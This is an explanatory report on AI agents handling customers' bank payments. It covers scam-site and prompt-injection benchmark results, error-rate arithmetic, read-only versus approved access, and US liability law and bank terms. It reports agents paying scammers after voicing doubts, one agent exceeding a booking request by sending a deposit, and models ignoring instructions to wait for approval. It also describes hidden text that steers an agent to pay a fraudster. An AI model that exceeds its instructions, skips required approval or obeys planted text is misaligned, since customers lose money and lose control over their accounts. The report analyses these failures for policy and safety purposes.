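In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how a customer's agent handles ordinary fraud. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, from fake shops to bogus investment schemes, and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. They then had agents run errands on these sites, using six models, most of which were their makers' smaller and cheaper ones.

The agents completed 94% to 100% of the errands on legitimate sites. On the scam sites, they made the payment or took another harmful step in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. They complied with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for log-in details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

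In 45% of successful scams, the agent mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. The agents recognized 97% of the scam sites when the researchers asked them directly whether a site was a scam. Agents that had voiced a concern and paid anyway usually gave the user's request as their reason. One agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private owner and then sent it, although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent.

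That agent both fell for a scam and exceeded its instruction. The customer had asked for a booking, and the agent treated her request as permission to accept any terms the site added. The fraudster asked the agent for money as he would have asked a person, and didn't need hidden text.

In runs with three of the models, the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that some websites might be scams. This warning reduced successful scams by 24 percentage points and completed errands on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that the payments were real made almost no difference. An agent's maker could include such a warning by default, without help from a bank.

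The results may not fully apply to real shopping. Wu and colleagues made sure a warning sign was visible before the agent paid, but a fake shop outside the study may look normal until the goods fail to arrive. They also had no human comparison group, so the study doesn't show whether the agents were easier to fool than their owners.

#### Resistance to prompt injection

Results on prompt injection vary greatly between models. In *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 40 tasks, attacks on agents without added defenses succeeded in about 15% to 20% of runs on average, depending on whether an AI judge or a fixed set of rules judged success.

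That average can mislead anyone judging the newest agents. *ANGLER* (2026) used an attacker that adapts to its target. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, failed against 29% to 42% of attacks delivered through web pages, depending on the type. The much newer GPT-6.1 Sol failed against 0.5% or fewer, but it still failed against about a third of attacks placed directly in its prompt. A stranger will usually find it harder to insert text into a customer's prompt than to plant it on a page her agent might visit.

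Attackers plant instructions for AI agents on web pages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) draws on 32,187 real examples found on live pages between September 2025 and September 2026, but these don't show how often agents obeyed the instructions or lost money. In the paper's tests of 16 models as detectors, even the leading ones raised many false alarms. A false alarm about the electric company's website, for example, can leave a customer's bill unpaid.

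The progress in *ANGLER* is impressive, but designing a payment system around the hope that prompt injection will disappear would be a mistake. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

### How small error rates add up

An agent can do well in a test and still make a mistake in most households that use it. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of making an error on each payment, independent of the others. The chance that it makes 200 payments without an error is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. A household with 15 bills a month would reach 200 payments in just over a year.

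A customer could easily miss the problem in a short trial. At a 0.5% error rate, a customer who let this agent make 100 payments would see no errors about 61% of the time. But if a bank had a million customers who each made 15 payments a month this way, the same rate would produce 75,000 errors a month. Most might be trivial, but staff would still have to answer customers' calls about them.

Real errors aren't independent, though. An agent that can't read one electric company's bills may get them wrong every month and handle everything else perfectly. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer households, each with many of them. Similarly, in *Bank-World*, Grok double-charged the customer in all eight attempts at the same job.

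Checks can make a large difference even if they miss some errors. If the bank in the illustration stopped nine errors in ten, the chance of at least one getting through in 200 payments would fall from 63% to about 10%.

The scam results need a similar adjustment, for how often agents encounter scam shops, to serve as a forecast. If an agent falls for 20% of the scam shops it visits, but only one in 1,000 shops it visits is a scam, it would be cheated on about one purchase in 5,000. A customer's risk depends heavily on where her agent shops, which none of these tests measured.

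### What approved access would change

A read-only connection and permission to make payments within limits that the bank enforces have different effects on the four failures:

| Failure | Read-only connection | Approved payments with limits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an instruction | Prevents a wrong payment through the connection, but not wrong advice | Limits the size of the mistake |
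| The agent exceeds an instruction | Prevents unrequested payments through the connection, but not unwanted use of the data | Prevents payments outside the permission, but not unwanted ones within it |
| The agent falls for prompt injection | Prevents payments through the connection, but not leaks of data | Limits the loss |
| A thief's agent has the customer's password | Leaves the failure untouched | Leaves the failure untouched |

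None of the tests compared agents that used passwords with agents that had approved access, so much of the table is based on how the connections work. The tests do provide some indirect evidence.

#### Misread instructions

Agents can still make mistakes when they use an approved connection. The *Bank-World* agents had proper banking tools and access to the relevant records, but still charged the customer twice. Even Akoya, which sells approved connections to bank data, warns in *AI agents have access. Can they trust the data?* (2026) that a secure API can return data that is out of date, incomplete or easy to misread, and that the agent may carry on without anyone noticing.

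Approved access reduces harm through payment caps and payee lists, which work regardless of why the agent got a number wrong, though small mistakes will still get through.

#### Exceeded instructions

The case for approved access is strongest for payments that don't match what the customer approved. All 41 such payments in *Bank-World* went through because the simulated banks relied on the agent to check that it had approval. A real bank that checked each payment against its approval would have stopped the $51,800 transfer automatically.

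That protection requires the bank to do the checking. Telling the agent to wait for approval is not enough, since three of the four models sometimes ignored that instruction. This also supports the banks' objection to password log-ins, where the bank has no record of the customer's permission and so can't check the payment against it.

Narrow permissions also matter. Muse reached the Signal message through a broad permission that its user had no reason to connect with Signal. A bank could make the same mistake by offering a single permission to "manage payments". An agent could then pay off a credit card early and leave too little for the rent without exceeding its permission.

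#### Prompt injection

Approved access doesn't affect whether an agent tries to follow a planted instruction. The *ANGLER* results suggest that the choice of model matters far more. But approved access does limit what the agent can do, since an agent with permission to pay only the electric company can't pay a stranger.

Keeping the password from the agent also prevents the agent from revealing it. This benefit may be smaller than expected, since agents in *ScamWorld* rarely gave up sensitive details. When the user's instructions included a password or security code, the agents never entered it on a scam site. The greater danger in that study was that the agent would pay the fraudster, and a read-only bank connection can't stop that if the agent also has a shopping wallet.

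#### Agents that work for thieves

A thief with a stolen password has no reason to ask for approved access, because he can log in as the customer and have his agent imitate her. AI may also make this kind of theft more common. Laura Spiekerman, a cofounder of the fraud prevention company Alloy, said in Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026) that AI was making fraud "so convincing and so cheap" that people needed to rethink how they store money.

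Approved access could still help indirectly. If customers didn't have to give agents their passwords, there would be fewer copies to steal, and legitimate agents would no longer trigger the same fraud alerts as thieves. How much this would help depends on how many customers switched, and there is no evidence on that yet. A thief could still break into a customer's account with the agent's maker and use whatever permissions she had granted. If those permissions were narrow, he could do less with them than with her bank password.

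#### Records of what agents do

Approved access would also make it easier to count mistakes. Akoya (2026) argued in August that when customers share passwords with an AI platform, there is no record of what they authorized or for how long. Akoya has a commercial interest in making this argument, but Mills's sources described much the same problem.

Robinhood may already have some of the missing figures. According to Pape, its accounts for agents keep the money separate, set limits and include a switch that shuts the agent off. The company could therefore count agents' payments and trades, how often customers used the switch and how much they lost. But these customers chose to let an agent trade for them, and they may be quite unlike a JPMorgan customer who wants her electricity bill paid on time.

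## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake

When an agent sends money to the wrong place and nobody can get it back, the loss falls on the customer, her bank or the agent's maker. For personal accounts in the United States, the main law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Regulation E, which implements the Act, limits what consumers lose to unauthorized electronic transfers, including debit card purchases and online bill payments. It doesn't cover business accounts or transfers made mainly to buy or sell shares, and a separate law covers credit cards.

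### Unauthorized transfers under Regulation E

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, publishes the rule with an official commentary. Under the definition in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if it meets three conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

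How much the customer then loses depends mainly on how quickly she reports the problem:

- If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her card or password, she loses at most $50.
- If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500.
- If she doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can lose everything a thief takes after that, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented it.

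The first two limits concern an "access device", the rule's term for a card, code or other means of getting into the account. If someone takes money without using one, a customer who reports it within the 60 days loses nothing. Carelessness doesn't reduce her protection, so the same limits apply even if she wrote her PIN on her debit card. If the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the customer authorized the transfer.

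The exception that matters most for agents covers anyone to whom the customer gave her card or password. That person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until she tells the bank that he no longer has her permission. Until then, under the commentary, she is "fully liable" even if he is a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave him.

If a woman lends her brother her debit card and PIN to withdraw $100 and he takes $600, she bears the whole loss. If a pickpocket takes the $600 instead and she reports it the next day, she loses at most $50. Much of the legal argument about AI agents is over whether the law treats a faulty agent like the brother.

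### Rights that a contract can't remove

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. Under a clause in Citi's *Terms & Conditions* that predates the bank's November changes, Citi considers any log-in with valid codes "to be duly authorized", whoever is using them. Read alone, the clause would make a customer bear the loss if a thief stole her password and moved her money. But Regulation E treats the thief's transfers as unauthorized, and the clause can't waive that protection.

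In December 2021 the CFPB published answers to banks' questions that applied the bar to shared log-ins. It said a bank can't rely on a clause that removes a customer's protection because she gave her account information to a third party, though she might still have given the third party actual authority to make transfers. OBA (2022), a bankers' association, called the CFPB's interpretation of liability "not favorable for banks" but noted that such documents clarify existing law and don't create new rules.

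The bar protects only rights that the law already gives customers. If Regulation E makes a customer bear a loss, her bank can repeat that in its contract without taking away any of her rights. The banks' new terms on agents therefore matter most where the law is unclear.

### A $200 instruction and a $2,000 payment

Suppose a customer tells her agent to pay a plumber $200, and it sends $2,000. The plumber has closed his business and disappeared, so the extra $1,800 is gone. Who bears the loss depends on how the agent got access to her account and why it made the mistake.

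| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | How clear the law is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent logged in with her password | The customer | Clear for a human helper, and probably the same for software |
| The agent had an access token with permission to pay | The customer or the bank | Unclear |
| She had withdrawn the agent's authority and told the bank | The bank | Clear for a human helper, and very likely the same for software |
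| Hidden text led the agent to pay a fraudster | The customer | Unclear |
| Hidden text led the agent to reveal her password, and the fraudster made the payment | The bank, apart from up to $50 | Fairly clear |

#### The agent had her password

Here the agent takes the brother's place, so the customer would probably bear the $1,800 loss. But no regulator or court has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone she gave access to, as Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna*, a Swedish news article on the American banks' terms.

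She could argue that the exception doesn't apply because it covers only a person to whom she gave the password, and software isn't a "person". The rule defines a person as a human being or an organization, such as a corporation or partnership, and an AI model is neither. But the definition of an unauthorized transfer also requires a person other than the consumer. If the agent isn't one, the bank can reply that she made the payment herself, using a tool.

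She might argue that the "person" was the company that runs the agent. But she gave that company her password, so the exception applies. On that reading, the dispute over the word "person" probably changes the reasoning more than the result.

A customer who shared her password only for budgeting has a somewhat better argument, because the commentary describes someone who was given authority to make transfers and exceeded it, and she never authorized any transfers. But the exception itself requires only that she handed over the means of access.

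Another possibility is that the bank made an error. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, notes that banks can be liable for incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones. It asks, but does not answer, whether an agent that uses a debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets has in effect stolen the card. In the plumber's case, the bank would say that it was instructed to send $2,000 and did so. The claim of error is stronger against the agent's maker, whose software received the instruction to pay $200.

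#### The agent had an access token

The exception for people the customer let in is harder to apply to an access token. It applies when she has furnished an access device, which the rule describes as something "that may be used by the consumer" to start transfers. She can't use the token herself, and the bank issued it to the agent's maker or to an aggregator. If the exception doesn't apply, the outcome depends on whether the agent had actual authority, and she had authorized only $200. On that reading, she could report the payment within 60 days and ask for all $1,800 back.

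The bank can reasonably reply that she signed in on its own page and approved the connection, which looks a lot like giving someone a means of access. It could also argue that she benefited from the payment, because $200 of it settled a real bill.

The outcome could depend on the bank's records. If they show that she set a limit of $250 and the bank still sent $2,000, the bank ignored a restriction it had agreed to enforce. If she approved the exact payment on her phone without noticing the extra zero, she authorized it. The case is harder if she gave only a general permission to pay bills and the bank never saw the figure of $200.

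Approved access can therefore leave a bank with more legal risk per mistake than a password log-in does, even if it leads to fewer mistakes. This may be partly why Bank of America wants to settle liability before it lets agents make payments.

#### She had already told the bank to stop the agent

Suppose the customer called the bank on Monday to say that the agent no longer had her permission, and the agent sent the $2,000 on Wednesday. The exception ended with her call, so the bank bears the loss. Under the commentary, her notice counts even if she gave it outside normal business hours. If the bank argued that it wasn't liable because software isn't a person, it would have to claim that the customer herself made a payment she had told it to refuse.

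However, the exception ends only when the customer notifies her financial institution, so if she only tells the agent or deletes the app, she could still bear Wednesday's loss. Revoking a token on the bank's own website should count as notice, since the bank carries out the request. It is less clear whether disconnecting the agent through an aggregator would count if the bank never received the message.

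#### A fraudster misled the agent

Now suppose an email contains hidden text telling the agent that the plumber charges $2,000 and has a new bank account. The agent sends the money to a fraudster.

The payment was made by an agent she had given access to her account, so the bank can treat it like any other mistake by that agent, and she would probably lose the $2,000. She could argue that the fraudster really initiated the payment by controlling her agent. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on a broad reading of "initiated", and the fraudster never had access to her account.

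The result changes if the hidden text makes the agent reveal her password and the fraudster logs in himself. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if the person who made it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud. Here he got the password from her agent, but the bank would struggle to show that she had given him any authority. If she reported the theft promptly, she would lose at most $50.

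So the same trick could cost the customer $2,000 if her agent makes a payment, or $50 if it gives up her sensitive details. In the scam-website tests by Wu and colleagues, agents made payments far more readily than they gave up such details, so the law probably protects the customer less against the more likely mistake.

### What the banks changed in their terms

Jamie Dimon raised liability on JPMorgan's 13 October earnings call. 24/7 Wall St.'s headline, *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026), was more definite than the social media post it was based on, in which Dimon warned that responsibility for misuse "could shift".

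JPMorgan also tightened its terms on 27 October, forbidding third parties from logging in with a customer's details, Colliander reported. Under the terms, a customer who gives an outside AI access anyway accepts all the risks and losses, even when the agent does something she didn't intend. Citi and PNC updated their terms in November, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, have attracted the most attention. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), tells customers that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank also reserves the right to block some tools. JPMorgan forbids password log-ins and makes customers responsible for any that get through. Wells Fargo's terms allow for agents but also leave the risk with the customer.

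*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new Section 15 of the bank's agreement, under which Wells Fargo considers an agent's transactions authorized by the customer "without further verification". The bank does not monitor or review what agents do, even when they act on manipulated information. It can require customers to register their agents. The section covers any software that acts for a customer, even if the software has no autonomy, so it could apply to a simple bookkeeping script as well as to Muse.

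The previous version of the policy, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), took effect in May and already made customers responsible for the people they appointed to use their accounts. This covered transactions the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. In November, Wells Fargo extended much the same approach to software.

#### Where the new terms matter

Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms apply only as far as the law allows. In the plumber's case, the terms change little if the customer shared her password, since she would probably bear the loss anyway. They also can't make her pay for losses caused by a thief who stole her password. They matter most for the token and the hidden text, where the law is unclear.

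Wells Fargo could argue that its clause doesn't waive anything, because the customer agreed to treat her agent's instructions as her own and so gave the agent actual authority to send whatever it sent. The customer could reply that she authorized only $200, and that a bank can't make an unauthorized transfer authorized by defining it that way. Her reply seems stronger to the extent that the clause applies to payments she plainly never wanted. If the bank's argument worked for agents, it seems a bank could use similar wording to remove most of Regulation E.

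#### Proof that the agent has lost its permission

Wells Fargo also requires customers to revoke an agent's authority promptly, keep proof that they did, and show it to the bank on request. American Banker cited Colliander as saying that Wells Fargo appeared to be the first bank to link a customer's responsibility to such proof. A spokesperson said customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it.

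If a customer disconnects her agent in the agent's own settings on Monday and doesn't tell Wells Fargo, the bank has no way to know that Wednesday's payment is unwanted. Under Regulation E, she bears that loss too.

If she did call the bank on Monday but can't produce a screenshot from the agent's settings, the exception in Regulation E still ends, because it requires only that she notify the bank. A bank that refused her refund for lack of a screenshot would be adding a condition to a right she can't sign away. It is still safest for her to contact the bank in writing and change her password, because a dispute over whether she called is hard to win.

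Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer does everything right and can prove that she told the agent to stop, but it carries on. For a personal account, the answer probably depends on whether the customer also told the bank. If she did, the bank should bear the loss.

Small businesses have less protection than consumers. Faisal notes that Wells Fargo's agreement excludes business accounts from the consumer liability limits. A café owner whose agent pays a supplier $2,000 instead of $200 would have to rely on her contract and other laws.

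### What regulators have said

Albu reported that regulators privately welcomed the October blocks, but that officials believe the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorize autonomous systems to make transactions and who is liable when something goes wrong. The token and hidden-text cases depend on these two points.

The Consumer Bankers Association, the banks' trade group, had been looking at the same problem for a year. Its *Agentic AI Payments*, which followed a fall 2025 symposium, has a chapter on what existing law covers and where it has gaps. Financial services lawyers told Law360, in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

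The courts may be slow to answer these questions, though. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case, and has customers give up class actions. The March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) also sends most disputes to arbitration. An arbitrator's decision usually binds only the two sides and often stays private, so customers might never hear that others had won their money back.

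On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' new liability policies. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking at whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. Neither report describes a finding against a bank.

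Regulators can welcome the blocks and object to the terms without contradiction, because the blocks prevent mistakes by agents, while the terms determine who pays for any that still happen.

Banks can defend the terms by pointing to their statements that the law comes first. Those statements may protect a bank in a legal dispute, but they do less for a customer who loses money, reads in capital letters that she used the agent at her own risk, and never asks for a refund she is entitled to. The bank could easily add a sentence telling her that she may still have rights under Regulation E and how to report a payment.

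### Making agent makers pay

The agent's maker is often best placed to prevent the mistake, because only the maker can fix the software that changed the customer's instruction. The customer gave a correct instruction for $200, and the bank carried out the instruction it received.

Typical software terms make it difficult to recover money from the maker. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A customer who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 of her $1,800, and someone on the free plan could recover at most $100.

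Banks also have trouble recovering losses from agent makers. A sample clause collected by Law Insider, written for older services that download account data, makes the third party the customer's legal agent and holds both "solely responsible" for losses. But the third party never signed the customer's contract with the bank, so in practice the bank can enforce the clause much more easily against the customer.

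#### A route in the existing rule

Regulation E might already cover some agent makers. It defines a financial institution to include a company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers, even if the company doesn't hold her account. A related provision, section 1005.14, covers payment services that have no agreement with the customer's bank. OBA gives the example of a person-to-person payment company whose access device is the log-on for its app.

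An agent that pays bills could fit that description. The customer signs in to the agent's app and tells it to pay $200, and the maker has no agreement with her bank. If the maker counts as a financial institution, her complaint about an incorrect transfer is much stronger, because the maker received an instruction for $200 and sent $2,000. The Act's bar on waivers would also apply to the maker's terms of service, so a $100 limit on liability couldn't remove her rights.

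This reading is untested for AI agents, and their makers would resist it. They could argue that they provide software and the bank provides the transfers, or that a log-on for a general assistant isn't a means of access to a bank account. These arguments are stronger for an agent that mostly plans holidays than for one whose maker advertises bill payment.

Section 1005.14 would also stop applying once the agent's maker had an agreement with the bank, which approved access normally involves. The two would need to agree on who pays for a mistake.

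#### Dividing the loss by contract

One workable arrangement is for the bank to refund the customer first and then recover the money from whoever caused the mistake. The agent's maker would pay if the agent misread $200 as $2,000, and the bank would bear the loss if it had ignored a $250 limit. If the customer had approved $2,000 on a screen that clearly showed the amount, she would bear the loss herself. She would deal only with the bank, while the bank and the maker argued about the cause.

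Bank of America may be moving towards an arrangement like this in its work with agent developers. The arrangement needs good records, because after a password log-in the bank may not know which company to bill.

The cost of covering an agent's losses might be manageable if serious errors are rare. Suppose an agent loses $1,800 once in every 10,000 payments. That would cost 18 cents per payment, or $2.70 a month for a customer who pays 15 bills. At one error in 1,000 payments, the cost would rise to $27 a month, and few customers would pay that to avoid handling their own bills. A maker that had to cover its agent's losses would therefore have a strong reason to reduce them.

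Liability would also favor large companies. If a faulty update overpaid 10,000 plumbers by $1,800 each in one night, Meta could absorb the $18 million loss. A start-up probably couldn't, so its promise to pay would be worth little to the bank or the customer. Banks could require insurance, or set lower payment limits for small developers until their agents had a track record. Either measure would keep some small developers in the market, though at a disadvantage to Meta.

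The fiduciary duty that Smith and her colleagues propose would cover losses that Regulation E doesn't, such as the cost of an expensive loan that an agent steered a customer into. The customer approved every payment on the loan, so none was unauthorized.

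## Whether customers have a legal right to send an agent

No US law clearly stops a bank from refusing customers' agents, and a bank that may have to pay for an agent's mistakes will want to choose which ones it admits. Customers' best legal argument is Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, which entitles consumers to information about their own accounts but doesn't mention payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote a detailed rule to implement it, but a court has barred the agency from enforcing that rule.

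### What Section 1033 covers

The section appears in the U.S. Code as *Consumer rights to access information*. It requires a bank, when a consumer asks, to give her the information it holds about a product she got from it, including her transactions and the costs and charges on her account. The information must be in an electronic form she can use.

The bank can withhold confidential commercial information, such as the formula behind a credit score, and anything it collected to prevent fraud. It can also withhold information that another law keeps confidential or that it can't retrieve in the ordinary course of business. For example, a customer is entitled to learn that she paid three overdraft fees in March, but not how the bank's fraud software scored her last log-in.

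She can clearly ask for this information herself. She could download a year of transactions and give the file to any agent she liked without the bank's approval. But the file would soon be out of date, and an agent that times her bills around her wages needs today's balance. The dispute is about whether the agent can ask the bank directly.

### Whether an AI agent can ask for her

For this purpose, the U.S. Code's definition of a consumer includes both an individual and any "agent, trustee, or representative" who acts for her. In law, "agent" normally means a person or company that acts for someone else, so the company that runs an AI model is a more plausible candidate than the model itself, as under Regulation E. For a customer who uses Muse, the question is whether Meta is her agent or representative.

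The argument that Meta acts as a customer's representative relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. The customer asks for her balance, and Meta's software fetches it for her. The CFPB adopted a similarly broad reading in its 2024 rule, which treats a third party as a representative if it follows set procedures and accepts certain obligations. The agency estimated that more than 100 million US consumers had already shared data through third parties, so a much narrower reading would remove the legal basis for a very common practice.

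The E-Sign Act, an older federal law on electronic contracts, offers some support for the view that customers have a right to send an agent. Its *Definitions* section counts a consumer's "legal representative" as a consumer. Congress left out the word "legal" in Dodd-Frank, which suggests that it meant to cover a wider group.

The argument against such a right relies on the words listed with "representative" in Dodd-Frank, "agent" and "trustee". The CFPB noted in *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), its request for comments on rewriting the rule, that agents and trustees traditionally owe fiduciary duties, including loyalty and confidentiality. A "representative" should arguably owe them too. An AI agent's maker that takes a commission for recommending an 11% loan over a 9% one would not meet that standard. The E-Sign Act can also support this argument, because it has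 a separate term, "electronic agent", for a computer program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and Congress did not use that term in Dodd-Frank.

American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees* reported that some banks read the law as requiring them to share data only with the consumer, not with "third-party middlemen". That reading is hard to reconcile with a definition of "consumer" that includes agents and trustees.

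The fiduciary argument is more serious, but if every representative must be a fiduciary, the word "representative" adds very little to "agent". The CFPB itself asked what difference would remain between the two. The broad reading therefore seems somewhat stronger, though a court could reasonably disagree. In *On Reconsideration* (2025), the law firm Morrison Foerster expected the choice of reading to play a significant role in payments by AI agents, and noted that bank groups wanted the narrower one.

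An agent maker that accepted the kind of fiduciary duty that Smith, Wu and King propose would have a good claim to be a representative even under the narrower reading. Meta could strengthen its legal position by promising to put Muse's users first, but it would give up any money it might make by steering them.

### The 2024 rule and its suspension

The CFPB finalized its rule in October 2024, and banks sued the same day. The plaintiffs were Forcht Bank, a national banking association and a state one. Banks said the agency had exceeded its powers and would make them build expensive connections without letting them recover the cost, according to Columbia Gorge News. The agency then changed leadership and turned against its own rule:

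- **July 2025:** The court paused the case after the CFPB said it wanted to re-examine the rule and fix its defects.
- **August 2025:** The CFPB asked for comments on who can be a representative, who should pay for access, data security and privacy.
- **October 2025:** The court suspended the rule's deadlines and barred the CFPB from enforcing it until the agency finished its reconsideration.
- **January 2026:** The CFPB dropped a plan to issue a quick interim rule and chose the full process, with public comment, as CU Times reported in *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite* (2026).
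- **March 2026:** An appeals court put the appeals against the October order on hold.
- **April 2026:** The first deadline, for banks with at least $250 billion in assets, passed without effect.
- **August 2026:** The CFPB sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review.

The proposal was still under review in October, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing technology to banks. The 90 days allowed for such reviews ended in early November, but reviews can run longer. The CFPB does not appear to have published the proposal by early December. Once it does, the public will typically have 60 days to comment, so a final rule is unlikely before well into 2027.

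Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reported that experts expected further lawsuits from either banks or financial technology companies, depending on how the new rule treats fees.

The 2024 rule is still in the federal regulations, but banks face no penalty from the CFPB for ignoring it. Section 1033 itself also remains law. However, it begins with "Subject to rules prescribed by the Bureau", so a bank can argue that it has no duty to share anything until a working rule exists. Customers would have trouble testing that argument, because courts have generally held that consumers can't sue under this part of Dodd-Frank and must rely on regulators to enforce it.

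For now, the read-only access that JPMorgan and Citi allow depends mostly on the banks' own policies and contracts. Customers have little federal protection if their bank withdraws it.

### What the rule would require of banks

The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) would still leave banks free to do much of what they announced in October:

| What a bank might want to do | What the 2024 rule would allow if it took effect |
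|---|---|
| Keep customers' passwords off its data connection | The bank would have to do this |
| Refuse read access to every AI agent | Probably not, unless the bank could name a specific risk that they all shared |
| Refuse an agent whose maker won't say who it is | Yes |
| Supply a balance but leave out the account's interest rate | No |
| Charge Plaid for customers' data | No |
| Refuse to carry out an agent's payment | Yes |

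A bank would have to offer a data connection for approved third parties and a way for customers to get the data themselves. It would have to supply at least 24 months of transactions, plus balances, upcoming bills and the account's terms. The CFPB's *Requirements applicable to developer interface* would require the connection to respond properly to at least 99.5% of requests each month.

#### Passwords

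The rule supports the banks' strongest objection by forbidding them to let a third party reach the data connection with the customer's own log-in. The rule doesn't directly outlaw screen-scraping of a bank's ordinary website, but it removes much of the excuse for scraping by guaranteeing another way to get the data.

JPMorgan's and Citi's October policies look broadly compatible with this. A US bank policy that copied BMO's wording and applied it to approved data connections would be much harder to reconcile with it.

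#### Grounds for refusing an agent

Banks could still turn companies away for security reasons. Under the CFPB's *Interface access*, a refusal has to relate directly to a specific risk the bank knows about, and the bank has to apply the same policy to everyone. Dimon's warning about thousands of rogue agents would probably be too general to justify a refusal. Evidence that a particular agent had shown one customer's balance to another would be a much stronger reason.

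A bank might reply that prompt injection is a specific risk and affects every AI agent. That is reasonable, but the bank would have to apply the same argument to its own commercial partners. It couldn't admit one company's model and refuse a competitor with equally good security.

A bank could easily justify refusing any company that offered no evidence of adequate security, or that didn't publish its legal name, website, contact details and a standard company identification number. Meta could meet these conditions without difficulty, but a student who built an agent over a weekend probably couldn't.

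#### Limits on the agent's maker

The rule would also restrict what the agent's maker does with the data. Consent would last at most a year, and the company could use the data only as reasonably needed for the service the customer requested. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment* explains that the company would need separate consent for targeted advertising, cross-selling or selling the data. For example, if a customer asked Muse for help with a budget, Meta couldn't use her mortgage balance to choose her advertisements unless she separately agreed to that.

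The customer has to sign the authorization herself, so an assistant that renews its own access every year, as in FDX's example, would have trouble showing valid consent. But these protections don't help customers while the CFPB can't enforce the rule.

### Data but not payments

Section 1033 covers requests for information, not instructions to move money, such as paying the electric company $200. A bank could therefore comply fully with the 2024 rule and still refuse to let any outside agent make payments or transfers.

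The rule comes closest to covering payments by requiring banks to share the details needed to start one, such as an account and routing number. An agent could give these to the electric company, which could then collect the $200 from the customer's account through the ACH network, the system that handles many automatic bill payments in the United States. The customer would still have to authorize the payment, but her bank would not have to take instructions from the agent.

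Sharing an account number works for companies that collect payments from customers' accounts. It is less helpful to a customer who wants to send money to her sister, or move $5,000 to a savings account on a day her AI agent chooses. A bank can also supply a substitute number, provided it doesn't use the substitute as a pretext to restrict competition.

### Fees for customers' data

In summer 2025, JPMorgan sent data aggregators such as Plaid a list of proposed fees for access to its customers' data, Columbia Gorge News reported. The bank reached agreements later that year, but the prices do not appear to be public. JPMorgan says the fees help pay for a system that protects customers' data. This is a fair argument, because connections cost money to run and a ban on fees could make customers who never use outside apps subsidize those who do.

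Agent makers have reason to worry about fees, because a bank that has to admit an agent could still keep it out by making it too expensive to run. The aggregator pays the fee first but will probably try to pass the cost on to the agent's maker.

The structure of the fee matters as much as its level. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026) cited a law firm's report that the CFPB was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. Suppose a bank allowed 100 free requests per customer each month and then charged one cent for each. A budgeting app that checked a customer's balance once a day would make about 30 requests, all of them free. An agent that checked every hour would make 720, which would cost $6.20. With a million such customers, the agent's maker would owe $6.2 million a month, a charge the bank's own assistant would not face.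 Meta could pay that, but a start-up might have to check less often and fail to notice in time that a bill would overdraw the account.

A fee limited to the bank's actual costs would be harder to use against competitors, and the CFPB has asked whether to cap fees. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) argues that attention to fees has overshadowed the rule's larger duties, such as building the connections and protecting the data. But those duties may help little if a small agent maker can't afford to use the connection.

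New York could decide the question through state law. Two matching bills introduced there in March would ban fees for transferring customers' data to authorized third parties, extend the right to small businesses, and apply to banks elsewhere that serve New York residents. Violations could cost up to $10,000 each. Both bills were still in committee in October.

### Contracts and hacking law

A bank can turn away an agent that uses a customer's password without needing a special law. At JPMorgan, for example, a customer who shares her password with an agent breaks her contract, and the bank can respond by blocking the log-in.

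The agent's maker hasn't signed that contract, so a company that wants to stop the maker may turn to laws against unauthorized computer access. The main federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the leading case on AI agents, the courts had to decide whether a user's permission was enough when the website's owner objected.

#### Amazon v. Perplexity

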